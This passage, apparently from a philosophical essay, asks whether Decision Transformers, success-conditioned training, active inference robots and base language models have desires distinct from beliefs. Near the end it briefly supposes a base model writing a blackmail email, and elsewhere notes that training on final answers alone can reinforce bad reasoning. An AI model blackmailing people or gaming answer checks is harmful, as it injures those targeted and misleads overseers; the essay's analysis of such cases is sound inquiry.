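One of Tolpin's experiments shows how easily wishful thinking can return. To approximate the weights, his program follows ten simulated runs at a time and makes extra copies of those that are doing well. He tested it on a slippery grid where the agent starts next to a swamp. Stepping away from the swamp is safer, but the shortest path to the goal risks slipping into it. When chance outcomes were drawn separately for each run, the resulting policy frequently took the risky path. Tolpin then changed the program so that two runs taking the same action on the same visit to a square had the same result, and the resulting policy mostly chose the safe step. A likely explanation is that, with separate draws, the program was selecting lucky runs as well as good policies.

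Tolpin's method and the repaired one can give different results. In his example, an agent chooses between ending a task at once for a reward of 1 and taking an action that earns nothing. The second action ends the task half the time and otherwise returns the agent to the same choice. Under the repaired method, the agent takes the reward 55 percent of the time, because the method counts the randomness of choosing again as valuable. Under Tolpin's method, the agent takes it 73 percent of the time, because each possible policy is committed to one action, so returning to the choice adds no value.

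On Tolpin's description of rewards, the policy's probability of 0.73 is closer to a measure of how strongly the robot prefers the hall than to a belief about what it prefers. He says that a large difference in reward expresses a strong preference and a small difference a weak one. Yet he interprets the probability as uncertainty about what the agent prefers, which makes it sound like a belief about a desire. In his method, the robot never observes anything that bears on its preferences, and the probability changes only if the rewards or the workings of the world change.

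## Decision Transformers and other models conditioned on an outcome

Control as inference assumes that a run goes well and calculates which actions probably led to that result. A simpler method is to train a network on records of past actors to predict what they did, given how well things turned out for them. Engineers then enter a good result and carry out whatever action the network predicts. The desired outcome is a number in the network's input, so if anything in the system is a desire, that number is the obvious candidate.

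### Scores as inputs

Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed a network that takes reward as an input instead of predicting it. He calls this input *desire(t)*. Suppose the charging robot earned 3 points in the ten steps after step 50. The training procedure gives the network the command "3 points in ten steps", along with what the robot sensed at step 50, and adjusts the network to produce the action the robot took. Any two moments in a run give one such example, so a run of 1,000 steps gives about half a million. After training, an engineer can ask for more reward in less time than the robot has ever managed.

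*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) does something similar with a transformer, the type of network behind GPT language models. Each record lists the reward still to come, the situation and the action for each step in turn. The network learns to predict only the actions. To use it, an engineer sets a target for the total reward, say 10. If the first action earns 3, the program lowers the target to 7 for the next step. If the action earns nothing, the target stays at 10.

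In one test by Chen and colleagues, an agent got a reward for reaching a door only if it had picked up a key two rooms earlier. Random actions succeeded 3.1 percent of the time. After training on 10,000 random runs, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6 percent of the time, while a network that imitated the same runs without seeing their scores succeeded 1.6 percent of the time. In the games and simulated robot tasks where the researchers varied the target score, higher targets went with higher actual scores.

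The Decision Transformer paper also tested whether the target only makes the model copy the runs that reached it. On robot tasks with plenty of data, a network that imitated only the best 10 percent of runs had an average score of 56.7, and the Decision Transformer averaged 56.1. With little data, the Decision Transformer did better than that network on all four Atari games tested, so it can also learn something from the poorer runs.

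The target can be a score or a particular situation, such as being in the kitchen. *RvS* (2021) treats networks given either kind of target as versions of one method. Researchers still use this method. For example, *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version that is given several target scores at once.

### Copying lucky gamblers

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what such a network would do with unlimited records and perfect training. In situation s with target g, it takes action a with probability:

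π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here β(a | s) is how often past actors took action a in situation s. The fraction is how often they reached g after taking a in s, divided by how often they reached g from s overall. In the lever box, if past actors pressed each lever half the time, a network with a target of 1 presses left with probability 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.7, or 64 percent, whereas the planner pressed left every time.

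The habits of past actors can do more damage than this. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a case in which the better action is rare in the records. Suppose the better action succeeds 90 percent of the time but past actors chose it in only 10 percent of runs. In the remaining runs they chose another action, which succeeds 10 percent of the time. Successful runs with each action then make up 9 percent of the records, so a network conditioned on success chooses each action half the time. It succeeds in 50 percent of its runs, when it could succeed in 90 percent by always choosing the better action.

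Luck causes a similar problem. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with one safe action, which always earns a reward of 1, and two gambles. One gamble earns 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and the other never earns exactly 1. The training records contain equal numbers of all three. Of the runs that scored 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third won the first gamble. A network trained on these records and given a target of 1 therefore takes that gamble a third of the time, and its average reward is −0.17. More records of the same kind would not help, because lucky gambles would still make up a third of the runs that scored 1.

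*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between a guaranteed reward of 10 and a 1 percent chance of 100. If the engineer sets the target to 100, the highest score in the records, the network chooses the 1 percent chance and averages 1. As with the robot that was too confident about the kitchen door, the method assumes good luck that the agent cannot produce.

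Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that the method can find the best policy if actions have fixed results, the engineer asks for the best possible score, and the records contain that score. Even then, it may need an enormous number of records, because it learns from the scores of whole runs. Suppose one robot went from the bedroom to the hall and got lost, while another went from the study through the hall to the charger. A value learner can combine the two runs into a route from the bedroom to the charger, but a network given a high target score in the bedroom has no successful run from there to imitate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this the central limitation of Decision Transformers and covers several later versions meant to overcome it.

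Schmidhuber had already suggested correcting for luck by using expected rewards as commands instead of the rewards a run happened to get. Paster and colleagues do this by training a second network to sort runs into groups, so that a run's group gives no information about how chance events turned out. They then give each run the average score of its group. In the gambling example, lucky and unlucky gambles both get −2.5, only the safe action gets a 1, and a network with a target of 1 always takes the safe action.

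Yang and colleagues object that two different behaviours can have the same average score, and a network conditioned on that average may mix them. Their method replaces the score with a learned summary of the rest of the run. Training prevents the summary from containing anything about later rewards or situations that was still a matter of chance. A value function then estimates how much reward each summary would lead to, and the program picks the one with the highest estimate. Like the repair to control as inference, this separates what the agent can choose from what it can't. It also brings back a value function, which Decision Transformers were meant to avoid.

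### Is the target a desire?

The target looks like a desire on the first of the four questions, whether the state changes when it disagrees with the world. Subtracting 3 from 10 is like crossing butter off a shopping list, since the robot is still trying to get 10 in total. The target stays high after a bad start, even when there is no longer time to reach it, whereas the hospital robot dropped intentions that had become impossible.

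In one version of Schmidhuber's method, the network also receives its commands from earlier in the run, which the program rewrites to match what the robot achieved. These past commands work like the detective's list, while the current command works like the shopper's. Schmidhuber remarks that the network "always acts as if its life so far has been perfect".

The second question is whether the system acts to remove the disagreement. In predictable settings it usually does, as the link between targets and scores shows. Gambling for 100 is consistent with this, because someone who wanted exactly 100 would be right to gamble if the alternative were a certain 10. Paster and colleagues' example is better evidence against it. Anyone who wanted a score of 1 and knew the odds would take the safe action every time, but the network gambles in a third of its runs. An accurate forecast of what successful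 actors did explains that rate exactly.

A Humean could reply that the network wants to do what successful actors did. That desire would fit the network's choices, but positing it adds nothing to the forecast unless the network would also find other ways to resemble those actors.

During training, the number given to the network records how much reward followed, and it is always correct. When an engineer enters 10 for a run that has not happened yet, there is no reward to record, and the number serves as an instruction. The engineer intends the network to reach that target, but the network was trained only to predict recorded actions.

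The fourth question is whether the factual and motivating parts can vary separately. Anyone can change the target without changing the network's weights, but *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that choosing a goal in this way can give a model false information about the world. In the paper's main example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, but the model can't see which box is which.

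Suppose an engineer gives this model the goal of ending up with the prize from box 1. In the records, this happened only when the prize was in box 1, so the model treats the goal as proof that the prize is there, though the real probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues solve this by treating the model's own choices as interventions, which can affect later events but are not evidence about earlier ones. Without this correction, changing the goal also changes the model's estimate of where the prize is. By contrast, changing how much the planner in the lever box valued food did not change its estimate of what each lever delivered.

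The target is therefore closer to an outside order than to the network's own desire, and the network responds to it by making a prediction. Butlin's view that learning from labelled examples does not give a system goals supports the same conclusion.

### One round of imitating success

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives a more favourable account of the method. He considers runs that either succeed or fail, and a new policy that copies the old policy's actions from the successful runs. He proves that this policy exactly solves a cautious optimisation problem. It makes the largest improvement possible without moving too far from the old policy, where improvement means how much better its choices are in the situations the old policy visited. In each situation, the distance between the old policy π₀ and the new policy π is:

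χ² = Σ π₀(a) × (π(a) / π₀(a) − 1)²

This measure strongly penalizes making rare actions more likely. Raising an action's probability from 1 to 10 percent adds 0.81 to the sum, while raising it from 50 to 59 percent adds 0.016.

The limit on this distance follows automatically from how much the old policy's choice of action affected its chance of success. To measure this effect, Russo divides the standard deviation of the actions' success rates by their average and squares the result. If all actions succeed equally often, the limit is zero and the policy stays the same.

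His example has two arms, with success rates of 0.495 and 0.505. The old policy pulls each half the time and succeeds in half its runs. Of those successes, 50.5 percent come from the better arm, so the new policy pulls it 50.5 percent of the time. The success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005. Always pulling the better arm would give 0.505, so one round closes only 1 percent of the gap.

Russo also proves that exact imitation of successful runs never lowers the success rate. The gambling example is consistent with this. If success means scoring exactly 1, the old policy succeeded half the time, and the network that imitates its successes does so 83 percent of the time, which is still worse than always playing safe.

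The guarantee applies only to success as the engineer defined it. Russo imagines 99 arms whose rewards average 0.5 and vary widely, and one arm whose rewards average 0.9 and vary little. Counting only fairly high rewards as successes helps the policy find the good arm. If the threshold is too high, the variable arms pass it more often than the good arm does, and the average reward falls below that of the old policy.

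### Many rounds with fresh data

Training again on the same successes would not improve the policy further, because 50.5 percent of them would still come from the better arm. But the new policy can make fresh runs, and a third policy can copy the successes among those. Each round multiplies the odds of pulling the better arm by 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02. If every round has enough runs for chance variation not to matter, the results are:

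| Rounds | Share of pulls on the better arm | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.5000 |
| 1 | 50.5% | 0.50005 |
| 50 | 73% | 0.5023 |
| 100 | 88% | 0.5038 |
| 230 | 99% | 0.5049 |

After one round, the policy predicts which arm another policy's past successes came from, and it barely favours the better arm. After 230 rounds, it predicts the latest successes just as accurately, but it now prefers the better arm. This preference arose because pulling that arm led to success slightly more often in each round, and training kept the successful runs. As with the Sokoban network's routes, accuracy does not explain the preference, since a policy that always pulled the worse arm would also predict its own successes perfectly.

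On Millikan's account, this gives the tendency to pull the better arm the function of producing success, because the success of earlier pulls explains why the tendency persists. The first round already contains a little of this selection, so the difference is one of degree. But function alone does not make the tendency a desire in the thin sense. If someone added a third arm that always succeeded, the policy would have no way to infer that it should pull that arm.

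Russo shows that repeated imitation can also become ordinary reinforcement learning. If the system collects fresh runs after every small weight update, imitating the successful ones changes the weights in the same direction as REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that directly adjusts a policy to raise its expected reward. This makes it hard to say that reinforcement learning can produce goals but imitation never can.

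It is still unknown whether many rounds always lead to a good policy. Russo notes that progress could stall because nothing forces the policy to keep exploring. If a small batch of runs happened to contain no successes with the better arm, the next policy would never pull that arm again.

### Imitating success in language models

Russo describes this kind of training as a core part of language models' post-training. Developers have a model write many answers, keep those that score well, and train the model to predict them. His examples include Meta's Llama models. STaR, a 2022 method, trains a model on its own written reasoning that reached the right answer. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, used successful answers to stabilise its reinforcement learning. Other developers trained models on those calls to external tools that improved the models' predictions.

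Luck matters less when a model writes an answer by itself, because each token it picks is added to the end of the text. Russo shows that in this setting, a model that predicts the successful answers well will also do well when it writes its own. But if the developers check only the final answer, a model can reach it through bad reasoning, and training will then teach the model to repeat that reasoning. Luck also matters more when other people are involved, and Paster and colleagues list holding a conversation among the tasks with unpredictable results.

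A model trained this way no longer needs a target in its input. Schmidhuber proposed something similar for his robots: a second network that copies successful behaviour without taking commands as input. An engineer can't change such a network's target by typing in a new number. Whatever favours success is in the weights, mixed with everything else the network has learned.

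## Active inference agents, which act on predictions

Active inference is the theory that agents act to make their own predictions or preferred observations come true. The prediction itself sets off the movement, whereas a Decision Transformer predicts what a successful actor would do and a separate program carries out the prediction. Active inference belongs to predictive processing, an approach in neuroscience and philosophy on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the prediction error, the difference between the predicted and actual input.

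In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) explain that a brain can reduce prediction error by revising its prediction or by changing the world so that the prediction comes true. A man who expects to feel his hand on the table but feels it in his lap can drop the expectation or move his hand to the table. Similarly, a hungry rat presses a lever that brings food because it predicts that it will press the lever and that its hunger will end. Some defenders of the theory conclude that brains have no separate desires. They call this the "desert landscape" view because it leaves only predictions in place of the goals, drives and rewards found in other theories.

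### One setting for yielding and pushing

A handshake robot shows how one prediction might serve as both a belief and a desire. According to a second-hand description from an artificial life conference, the robot predicted how a handshake would go, and a single setting determined how much it revised this prediction when it felt the other person's hand. Its handshake was limp when it adapted completely, and it forced its own grip on the person when it did not adapt at all.

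Suppose a robot predicts that its hand will be 10 centimetres above the table, but a person is holding the hand down, so the sensors report 0. The robot estimates the hand's position by taking a weighted average of the two. If the prediction has a weight of 4 and the sensation a weight of 1, the estimate is (4 × 10 + 1 × 0) / 5 = 8. The 8-centimetre difference between the estimate and the sensed position drives the motors, and the robot pushes upward. If the prediction has a weight of only 0.25, the estimate is 2.5 / 1.25 = 2, which is much closer to the sensed position, so the robot pushes a quarter as hard.

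If the person keeps holding on and each estimate becomes the next prediction, the stubborn robot's estimates fall from 8 to 6.4 and then 5.1, while the yielding robot's fall from 2 to 0.4 and then 0.08. Evidence eventually overrides even a heavily weighted prediction, unless the weight is so great that evidence has no effect. In predictive processing, this weight is called precision.

The handshake robot may come from the laboratory of Jun Tani at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST). Tani is among the speakers in ALIFE 2023's *Keynote Speakers* (2023), and his laboratory published an experiment of this kind the same year, though in that experiment a person held both the robot's arms instead of shaking its hand. Sawada, Ohata and Tani (2023), in *Human-Robot Kinaesthetic Interaction Based on Free Energy Principle*, used a humanoid robot called Torobo, whose network minimises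 a quantity called free energy:

free energy = w × complexity − accuracy

Accuracy measures how well the network's interpretation of what is happening predicts the sensed joint angles. Complexity measures how far that interpretation departs from what the network learned to expect. A large w penalizes such departures heavily, so the network keeps predicting its own movement. The mismatch between the predicted and sensed angles remains, and a person feels it as resistance at the joints.

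The researchers trained the network on four repeating arm movements and the probabilities of switching between them. While the robot performed one movement, an experimenter pushed its arms to make it switch to another. The experimenter needed significantly less force with w at 0.01 than with w at 0.1. Above 0.1, the robot resisted so strongly that the experimenter could do little but follow it. In *Leading or Following?*, Wirkuttis and Tani (2021) studied pairs of simulated robots that imitated each other. The robot with the larger setting tended to lead.

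These results suggest that a prediction can be more or less belief-like depending on one number, w. But w affected only how the network interpreted the present movement. The network's weights, which contained what it had learned, stayed fixed at every setting. Switches that had never occurred in training took more force to induce, and 6 of the experimenter's 30 attempts failed even with w at 0.01. So when the robot yields easily, that may be partly because the switch is familiar from training.

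Resistance is also weak evidence of a desire, since a stiff spring pushes back harder than a soft one though neither has desires. Sawada and colleagues describe a strongly resisting robot as having a strong intention, but they did not test whether it would find another way to complete its movement if someone blocked the usual one.

### The dark room

It seems that a system that only reduces prediction error could succeed by entering a dark, silent room, staying there, and predicting darkness and silence. People and animals don't do this, and critics argue that predictive processing can't explain why without desires.

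The usual reply gives the agent optimistic priors, which are expectations that its needs will be met. It expects a full stomach, enough water and a body temperature of around 37°C. When it gets hungry in the dark room, its stomach no longer matches its prediction, and it can remove the error only by leaving to eat. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, call this version optimistic predictive processing. They point out that the agent must keep expecting food and warmth even in places that have neither. To survive there, it needs priors that misrepresent those places.

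This reply explains why the agent leaves the room, but a Humean will say that it just calls desires expectations. The expectation of a full stomach persists when the stomach is empty and makes the agent eat, which fits Smith's description of a desire. On Millikan's account, the expectation's function depends on why it exists. If evolution kept it because it made animals eat, its function is to bring about a full stomach. A defender could answer that the ancestors of living animals were usually fed, so the expectation was also usually accurate, and evolution may have kept it both because it was accurate and because it made animals eat. It would then be closer to a besire than to a plain desire.

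The designers of an artificial agent have to supply its optimistic predictions. Junker and colleagues describe a 2009 simulation by Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who developed the theory, and others. The simulated agent first observed the correct sequence of movements without being able to intervene. The researchers then let it act, and it made its observations match the sequence it had learned. The agent had a goal only because the researchers had chosen what to show it, as is also true of a network that copies successful runs.

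### Choosing and learning what to want

Hunger may get the agent out of the room, but the agent still has to choose between a bakery and a fruit stall. The philosopher Colin Klein argued in 2018 that predictions alone do not explain such choices. If the agent represents how good each option is, it can compare them. Otherwise, it would need a long series of conditional predictions, such as "if I am hungry, have money and am not late, I will go to the bakery".

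Junker and colleagues add the case of Buridan's donkey, which stands between two equally attractive bales of hay. They don't see how the donkey could favour one bale if the predictions of eating each are equally precise. They reject the suggestion that random noise in the brain would break the tie, because the options would then no longer be equal. This seems hasty, because a program can give two options exactly the same value and pick one at random without changing the values. The donkey is therefore a weaker objection than the difficulty of comparing unequal options.

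In 2020, Klein raised a dilemma about learning. Suppose a woman's prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" makes her drink. The prediction must resist revision, because otherwise she could remove the error by no longer expecting to drink. Even a long walk while thirsty, with nothing to drink, would count as evidence that she does not drink when thirsty. But when she learns that the water is contaminated, she ought to revise the prediction at once. The prediction could include an exception for contaminated water, but it would also need exceptions for seawater, other people's glasses and many other cases, and she could hardly have been born with all of them.

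Klein thinks Humeans have an easier explanation. The woman's beliefs follow the evidence, and her desires can change separately, so she can come to prefer bottled water without changing her other beliefs. This draws on Lewis's view that any values can be combined with any degrees of belief.

A defender of predictive processing could split the woman's prediction into an evidence-resistant prediction that she will be neither thirsty nor ill and an ordinary, revisable one about what tap water does. News of contamination would then change only the second, and she would stop drinking from the tap. This explains the example without a list of exceptions, but it separates a state that resists evidence from one that changes with it, which is the distinction a Humean wanted. It also doesn't explain how she could come to like something new for its own sake, since that would change one of the evidence-resistant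 predictions.

### Clark's reply and the problem of the mug

The philosopher Andy Clark accepts that predictive processing must account for desires, but he denies that they are a separate kind of state. In *Beyond desire* (2020), he argues that they emerge from webs of prior "beliefs", some of which can bring about action. As Junker and colleagues explain his view, someone who wants coffee predicts what she would observe if she were already drinking it. This creates a prediction error, which she removes by making coffee. The prediction's precision determines how strongly it motivates her.

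The explanation therefore depends heavily on how the brain sets precision. The prediction of coffee should have high precision at breakfast and low precision during a fire. Junker and colleagues object that if the agent adjusts precision as she sees fit, the explanation covertly reintroduces her desires. *Desire and motivation in predictive processing* proposes that feelings help to adjust precision to the situation. On this account, no inner agent has to set the precision, though a Humean could reply that the feelings now play part of the role of desire.

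Yon and colleagues object more specifically that one state cannot represent both where a man's hand is and where he wants it to be. On this theory, he reaches for a mug by predicting that his hand is already holding it and giving little weight to the sensation that it is by his side. In the earlier example, the weight that made the robot push hardest also gave it an estimate 8 centimetres too high. A robot that relied on this estimate would misjudge where its hand was when it needed to know.

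If something disturbs people's hands during a reach, they can correct the movement as it unfolds, so they seem to act and monitor the action at once. Yon and colleagues allow that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires, but they argue that this cannot be true of every level. They also mention that people with drug addictions can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel compelled to take it. Clark could say that these people have one prediction about the drug's effects and another about taking it, but he would then need to explain why only the second leads them to act.

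Yon and colleagues saw a possible solution in newer models that have separate predictions about the state of the world and about the actions an agent could take. They wrote that theorists had not yet identified these predictions with beliefs and desires. Junker and colleagues later argued that something in such models does play the role of a desire.

### Expected free energy

The newer models, which Junker and colleagues trace to a 2015 paper by Friston and others, score possible plans by how things would go if the agent followed them. The score is the expected free energy, G, and lower is better. For a plan π with one step, a common form is:

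G(π) = E[H(o | s)] + D(Q(o | π) ‖ P(o | C))

The first term is ambiguity. Here s is a state of the world that the agent cannot observe directly, such as the colour of a wall, and o is what the agent would observe. H(o | s) measures how uncertain the observation would be even if the agent knew the state, and E averages this over the states the agent expects under the plan. Ambiguity is high if the agent would learn little about the world from its observations.

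The second term is risk. Q(o | π) is the probability the agent gives to each observation if it follows the plan, and P(o | C) is the preference distribution, which gives high probabilities to observations that the agent prefers. D measures how far apart the two are:

D = Σ Q(o | π) × log(Q(o | π) / P(o | C))

The agent usually chooses each plan with probability proportional to exp(−G), so plans with lower G are more likely. Its goal is in the preference distribution, whereas control as inference expresses the goal through a separate optimality variable.

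Suppose an agent prefers seeing red to seeing blue, and its preference distribution gives red 0.9 and blue 0.1. It can enter one of three rooms. The first two are brightly lit, so it would see the true colour of their walls. It is 80 percent sure that the first has red walls, but has no idea about the second. The third has a faulty lamp that makes any wall look red half the time and blue half the time.

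| Room | Chance of seeing red | Ambiguity | Risk | G | Probability of choosing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bright, probably red | 0.8 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Bright, colour unknown | 0.5 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 32% |
| Faulty lamp | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 1.20 | 16% |

The agent is equally likely to see red in the last two rooms, but it favours the bright one because it would learn the colour of the walls there. This gives the theory another answer to the dark room problem. An agent that is unsure about the world has a reason to explore, even if it isn't hungry.

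An engineer can make the agent more decisive by multiplying every score by a number greater than 1, called the precision of plans in these models. Multiplying by 5 raises the probability of the first room to 91 percent. Junker and colleagues use precision to explain dieting. An optimistic agent would have to keep predicting that it will not eat the cake. The newer kind can predict that cake would satisfy one of its preferences and still follow its diet, because it gives the plan to diet a high precision.

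### Is the preference distribution a desire?

Junker and colleagues argue that an active inference agent can have desires that are distinct from its beliefs. In the standard models, table A specifies what the agent expects to observe in each state, table B specifies how its actions change the state, and table C contains its preferences. They imagine an agent that prefers red and explores a world where everything is blue. It updates A and learns to expect blue everywhere, but its preference for red in C stays the same. So it believes that the world is blue and wants to see red, and the belief and the desire can each change without the other.

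Some of the theory's leading proponents describe C differently. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston wrote in their 2022 textbook that the agent has "an implicit prior belief that it will realize its preferences", and that this replaces value with belief. Junker and colleagues reply that "belief" in this literature means only a probability distribution, and that a distribution gets its direction of fit from how the rest of the system uses it.

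The blue world supports their reply. If C were a prediction of what the agent will see, the agent would predict red with probability 0.9, while A and B would lead it to predict blue with near certainty. No consistent set of probabilities includes both predictions. If C is a standard for comparing plans, there is no inconsistency.

C still seems strange as a desire in one respect. Suppose a fourth room is bright and certainly red. Its risk is log(1/0.9), or 0.11, which is worse than the 0.04 of the room that is only probably red. The agent therefore slightly favours the room where it might see blue. This makes C look like a prediction that red will turn up nine times in ten, which the agent tries to make accurate.

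But we can also rearrange the formula so that G is the average of −log P(o | C), which is low when the agent expects to see what it prefers, minus the information it expects to gain about the state. In this version, the agent does want red as much as possible, but it is also curious, and it has nothing to learn in a room whose colour it already knows. Both descriptions give every plan the same score, so we cannot tell from the agent's choices which is right.

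Junker and colleagues recognise that a separate table is not enough. They discuss a 2021 model by Sajid and colleagues in which the agent learns its preferences by counting what it observes. They imagine this agent ordering at random in the only restaurant in an Italian village. It happens to have spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, infers that it enjoys spaghetti, and orders it from then on. In Sajid and colleagues' simulations, an agent that met obstacles more often than its goal came to prefer the obstacles.

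People sometimes come to like what is familiar, but they can also reject a dish after one bite. The spaghetti-eating agent cannot, because the same evidence changes both what it expects and what it prefers. C is a separate table, but over time its contents and the agent's expectations change together. On the fourth question, whether the factual and motivating parts can vary separately, this agent therefore looks less Humean than one whose designers fix C in advance. Junker and colleagues conclude that the theory must either explain everything by one rule for updating beliefs or allow a different rule for learning values. They think the second option would let it explain more.

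Friston's broader free energy principle, that anything that persists will appear to model and predict its surroundings, also supports the desert landscape view. If every persisting thing really works only by minimising free energy, and no mechanism that does this can include desires, then there are no desires. But if the principle is only that we can describe such things as if they minimise free energy, it applies to rocks and oil drops as well as people, and we can't learn from it what is inside any of them. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer argued in 2022 that an organism can have desires even under the principle, and that terms in the expected free energy formula play the role of desires. Junker and colleagues agree about the terms, but base more of their case on how agents learn values.

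### Active inference in working systems

An artificial agent may count as an active inference agent without having a separate preference distribution. In Sawada and colleagues' robot, learned expectations drive the joints directly, so the robot is closer to the optimistic version. Other agents compare plans with a table of preferred observations, and an engineer could give them a different goal by changing the table.

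Researchers have built simulated agents and robots on the theory. Millidge compared a simulated active inference agent with standard reinforcement learners. His agent eventually did better than two of them at balancing a pole on a moving cart, but much worse than a simple policy-gradient method at landing a spacecraft. *Tactile-based Active Inference for Force-Controlled Peg-in-Hole Insertions* (2023) applied the theory to a robot that uses touch to fit a peg into a hole.

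Robotics research of this kind continued in 2026 with *Free-Energy-Gated Plasticity for Real-Time Online Motor Learning in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), which concerns robots that learn movements while in contact with people. In deep active inference, neural networks learn the agent's model. Workshop slides on this approach from OIST (2026) discuss the limits of other robot systems, including π0.6, which can fold laundry reliably without extra training but fully assembles a box only 20 percent of the time. One limitation the slides list is that "the robot does not know how to explore". The ambiguity term could help with this, since it favours plans that would give the robot more information about its surroundings.

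## Base language models, which only predict text

An active inference agent acts to make its predictions come true. A base language model, which is trained only to predict the next piece of text, also produces what it predicts when a program samples words from its predictions and adds them to the text. Whether these predictions have anything in common with desires depends partly on whether the model is being trained, processing existing text or generating new text.

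### Training, reading and writing

In training, prediction errors lead to changes in the network's weights, but its predictions can't change the text. The network is like Anscombe's detective, who corrects his list when it doesn't match the shopper's basket. Training lowers the network's log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. If it gave that word a probability of 30 percent, the loss is about 1.2.

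In reading, the weights stay fixed and new text changes only the forecast, which is how a belief should respond to evidence.

When the program writes, the world comes to match the network's state, because the text changes to follow the network's forecast. If the program draws "boiling" after "The kettle is", the text contains that word because of the forecast. But the match is looser than the one between a shopper's list and his basket. The network gave "boiling" a probability of only 20 percent, so its forecast was hardly a plan to write that word. The forecast matches only the word frequencies over many continuations. In 1,000 continuations, about 300 would begin with "on" and 200 with "boiling".

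### Carrying on or steering back

The boundary between a network and the code around it cannot settle whether the network has desires. One could say that the new word is only a side effect, since a separate program draws it. A network that forecast rain would not want rain just because someone had connected it to a sprinkler. But the charging robot's policy also consists of probabilities from which other code may pick an action, and nobody would deny that the robot had desires for that reason alone.

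A more useful test is whether the system acts to remove a mismatch between its forecast and the text. An experimenter can replace a word that the model has just written and see what it writes next. Suppose the model is writing a story in which Nora travels from London to Paris. It gives "train" a probability of 95 percent and writes it, and the experimenter changes "train" to "ferry". If the forecast worked like a desire for a train, the model should steer the story back to one, perhaps by having a storm cancel the ferry. We should instead expect a base model to describe the harbour and the crossing and do nothing to restore the train. In its training text, people who board ferries usually cross the sea. By this test, the word the model writes is a side effect of its forecast rather than a goal the model pursues.

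The test needs some care because characters in stories often pursue goals of their own. If Nora is desperate to reach Paris and the experimenter puts her on a train to Brussels, the model will probably have her notice the mistake and change trains. A model that only predicts what determined travellers do would write this too. To find out whether the model itself favours Paris, the experimenter could add a message telling Nora that the wedding she was travelling to has been cancelled. A model that only predicts text would let her go home, while one with its own desire to get her to Paris would tend to invent another reason for the trip.

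### The wants of characters

To predict what Nora does, the model has to represent her wish to reach Paris. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Jacob Andreas argues that language models sometimes form rough representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's author, or of people in the text. He also argues that these representations affect what the model writes, much as a person's state of mind affects what she says.

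Andreas illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another, and the rest believe both sets, including the contradictions. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles, none of which identified its author's type. A simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state partway through an article with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for one type of author, it wrote as that type 89 percent of the time.

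He finds something similar for what writers are trying to do. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network only to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its internal numbers tracked whether a reviewer was praising or criticising, and the researchers could use it to tell whether film reviews were favourable with 92 percent accuracy. They could also make the network write favourable or hostile reviews by fixing this number at a high or low value.

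A third study tested models on questions that people on the internet usually answer wrongly. The share of true answers rose from about 38 percent to 58 percent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith who wanted to tell the truth, and fell below 20 percent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories.

These results suggest that a desire represented in a model can shape the text it produces, but that does not make the desire the model's own. The same weights produced both the professor's answers and the conspiracy theorist's, and nothing in the reviews network counteracted the change when researchers reversed its attitude to a product. Andreas concludes that the encyclopedia network as a whole is not an agent with something to communicate, because it contradicts itself from one article to the next.

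He also suggests a way to tell beliefs from desires in an agent. A belief is a part of the agent's state that carries a lot of information about what the agent has observed. A desire is a part that is independent of those observations but carries a lot of information about what the agent does. By this standard, Nora's wish is her desire, but for the model it is closer to a belief about her, since it depends on the sentences the model has read about her. A desire of the model's own would have to come from its weights, which stay the same whatever it reads. We would expect such a desire to show up in many texts, whoever was speaking. For example, the model might tend to send travellers to Paris even in stories that gave them no reason to go.

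Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, draw a similar distinction between a simulator and the characters it simulates. The simulator is the base model plus the procedure that samples words from it and, usually, a user interface. A character can appear to have goals if the simulator plays it convincingly, but a system that holds a conversation this way doesn't act "for itself". They concede that this distinction begins to look "a little moot" once the role-play can affect the world, for instance by sending email.

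When a base model writes a blackmail email, knowing whether it wants the money or is only playing a blackmailer helps predict what it will do next, though the person who receives the email has little reason to care. If an engineer adds "The End" to the text, followed by the title of a soup recipe, a base model will probably write the recipe, whereas a system that itself wanted the money would look for another way to get it.

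A Humean might compare the model to an actor playing Macbeth, who doesn't want the crown of Scotland but does want to perform well. Perhaps the base model wants to predict well, and plays every character for that reason. This would be a desire in the thin sense only if the model tended to do whatever it believed would improve its predictions.

### What prediction can teach

Butlin gives a reason to doubt that training on text produces any goals of this kind. To pass his test of sensitivity to instrumental value, a system must learn from the effects of its outputs. But during training, a base model's output has no effect on its next input. Whatever it predicts after "The kettle is", the next word it receives is the one in the text. So the model cannot learn to choose a word because of the words that word will make possible.

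Butlin thinks this is easy to miss because of how people use these models. When a model writes a long passage, each word becomes part of its next input, so it would be useful for the model to prepare for later words. But during training it had no chance to learn this skill from the consequences of its own choices. Some translation programs compare several possible sentences before choosing one, and a network might learn to do something similar internally. Butlin denies that this would make the network an agent if it looked ahead only to improve its prediction of the next word.

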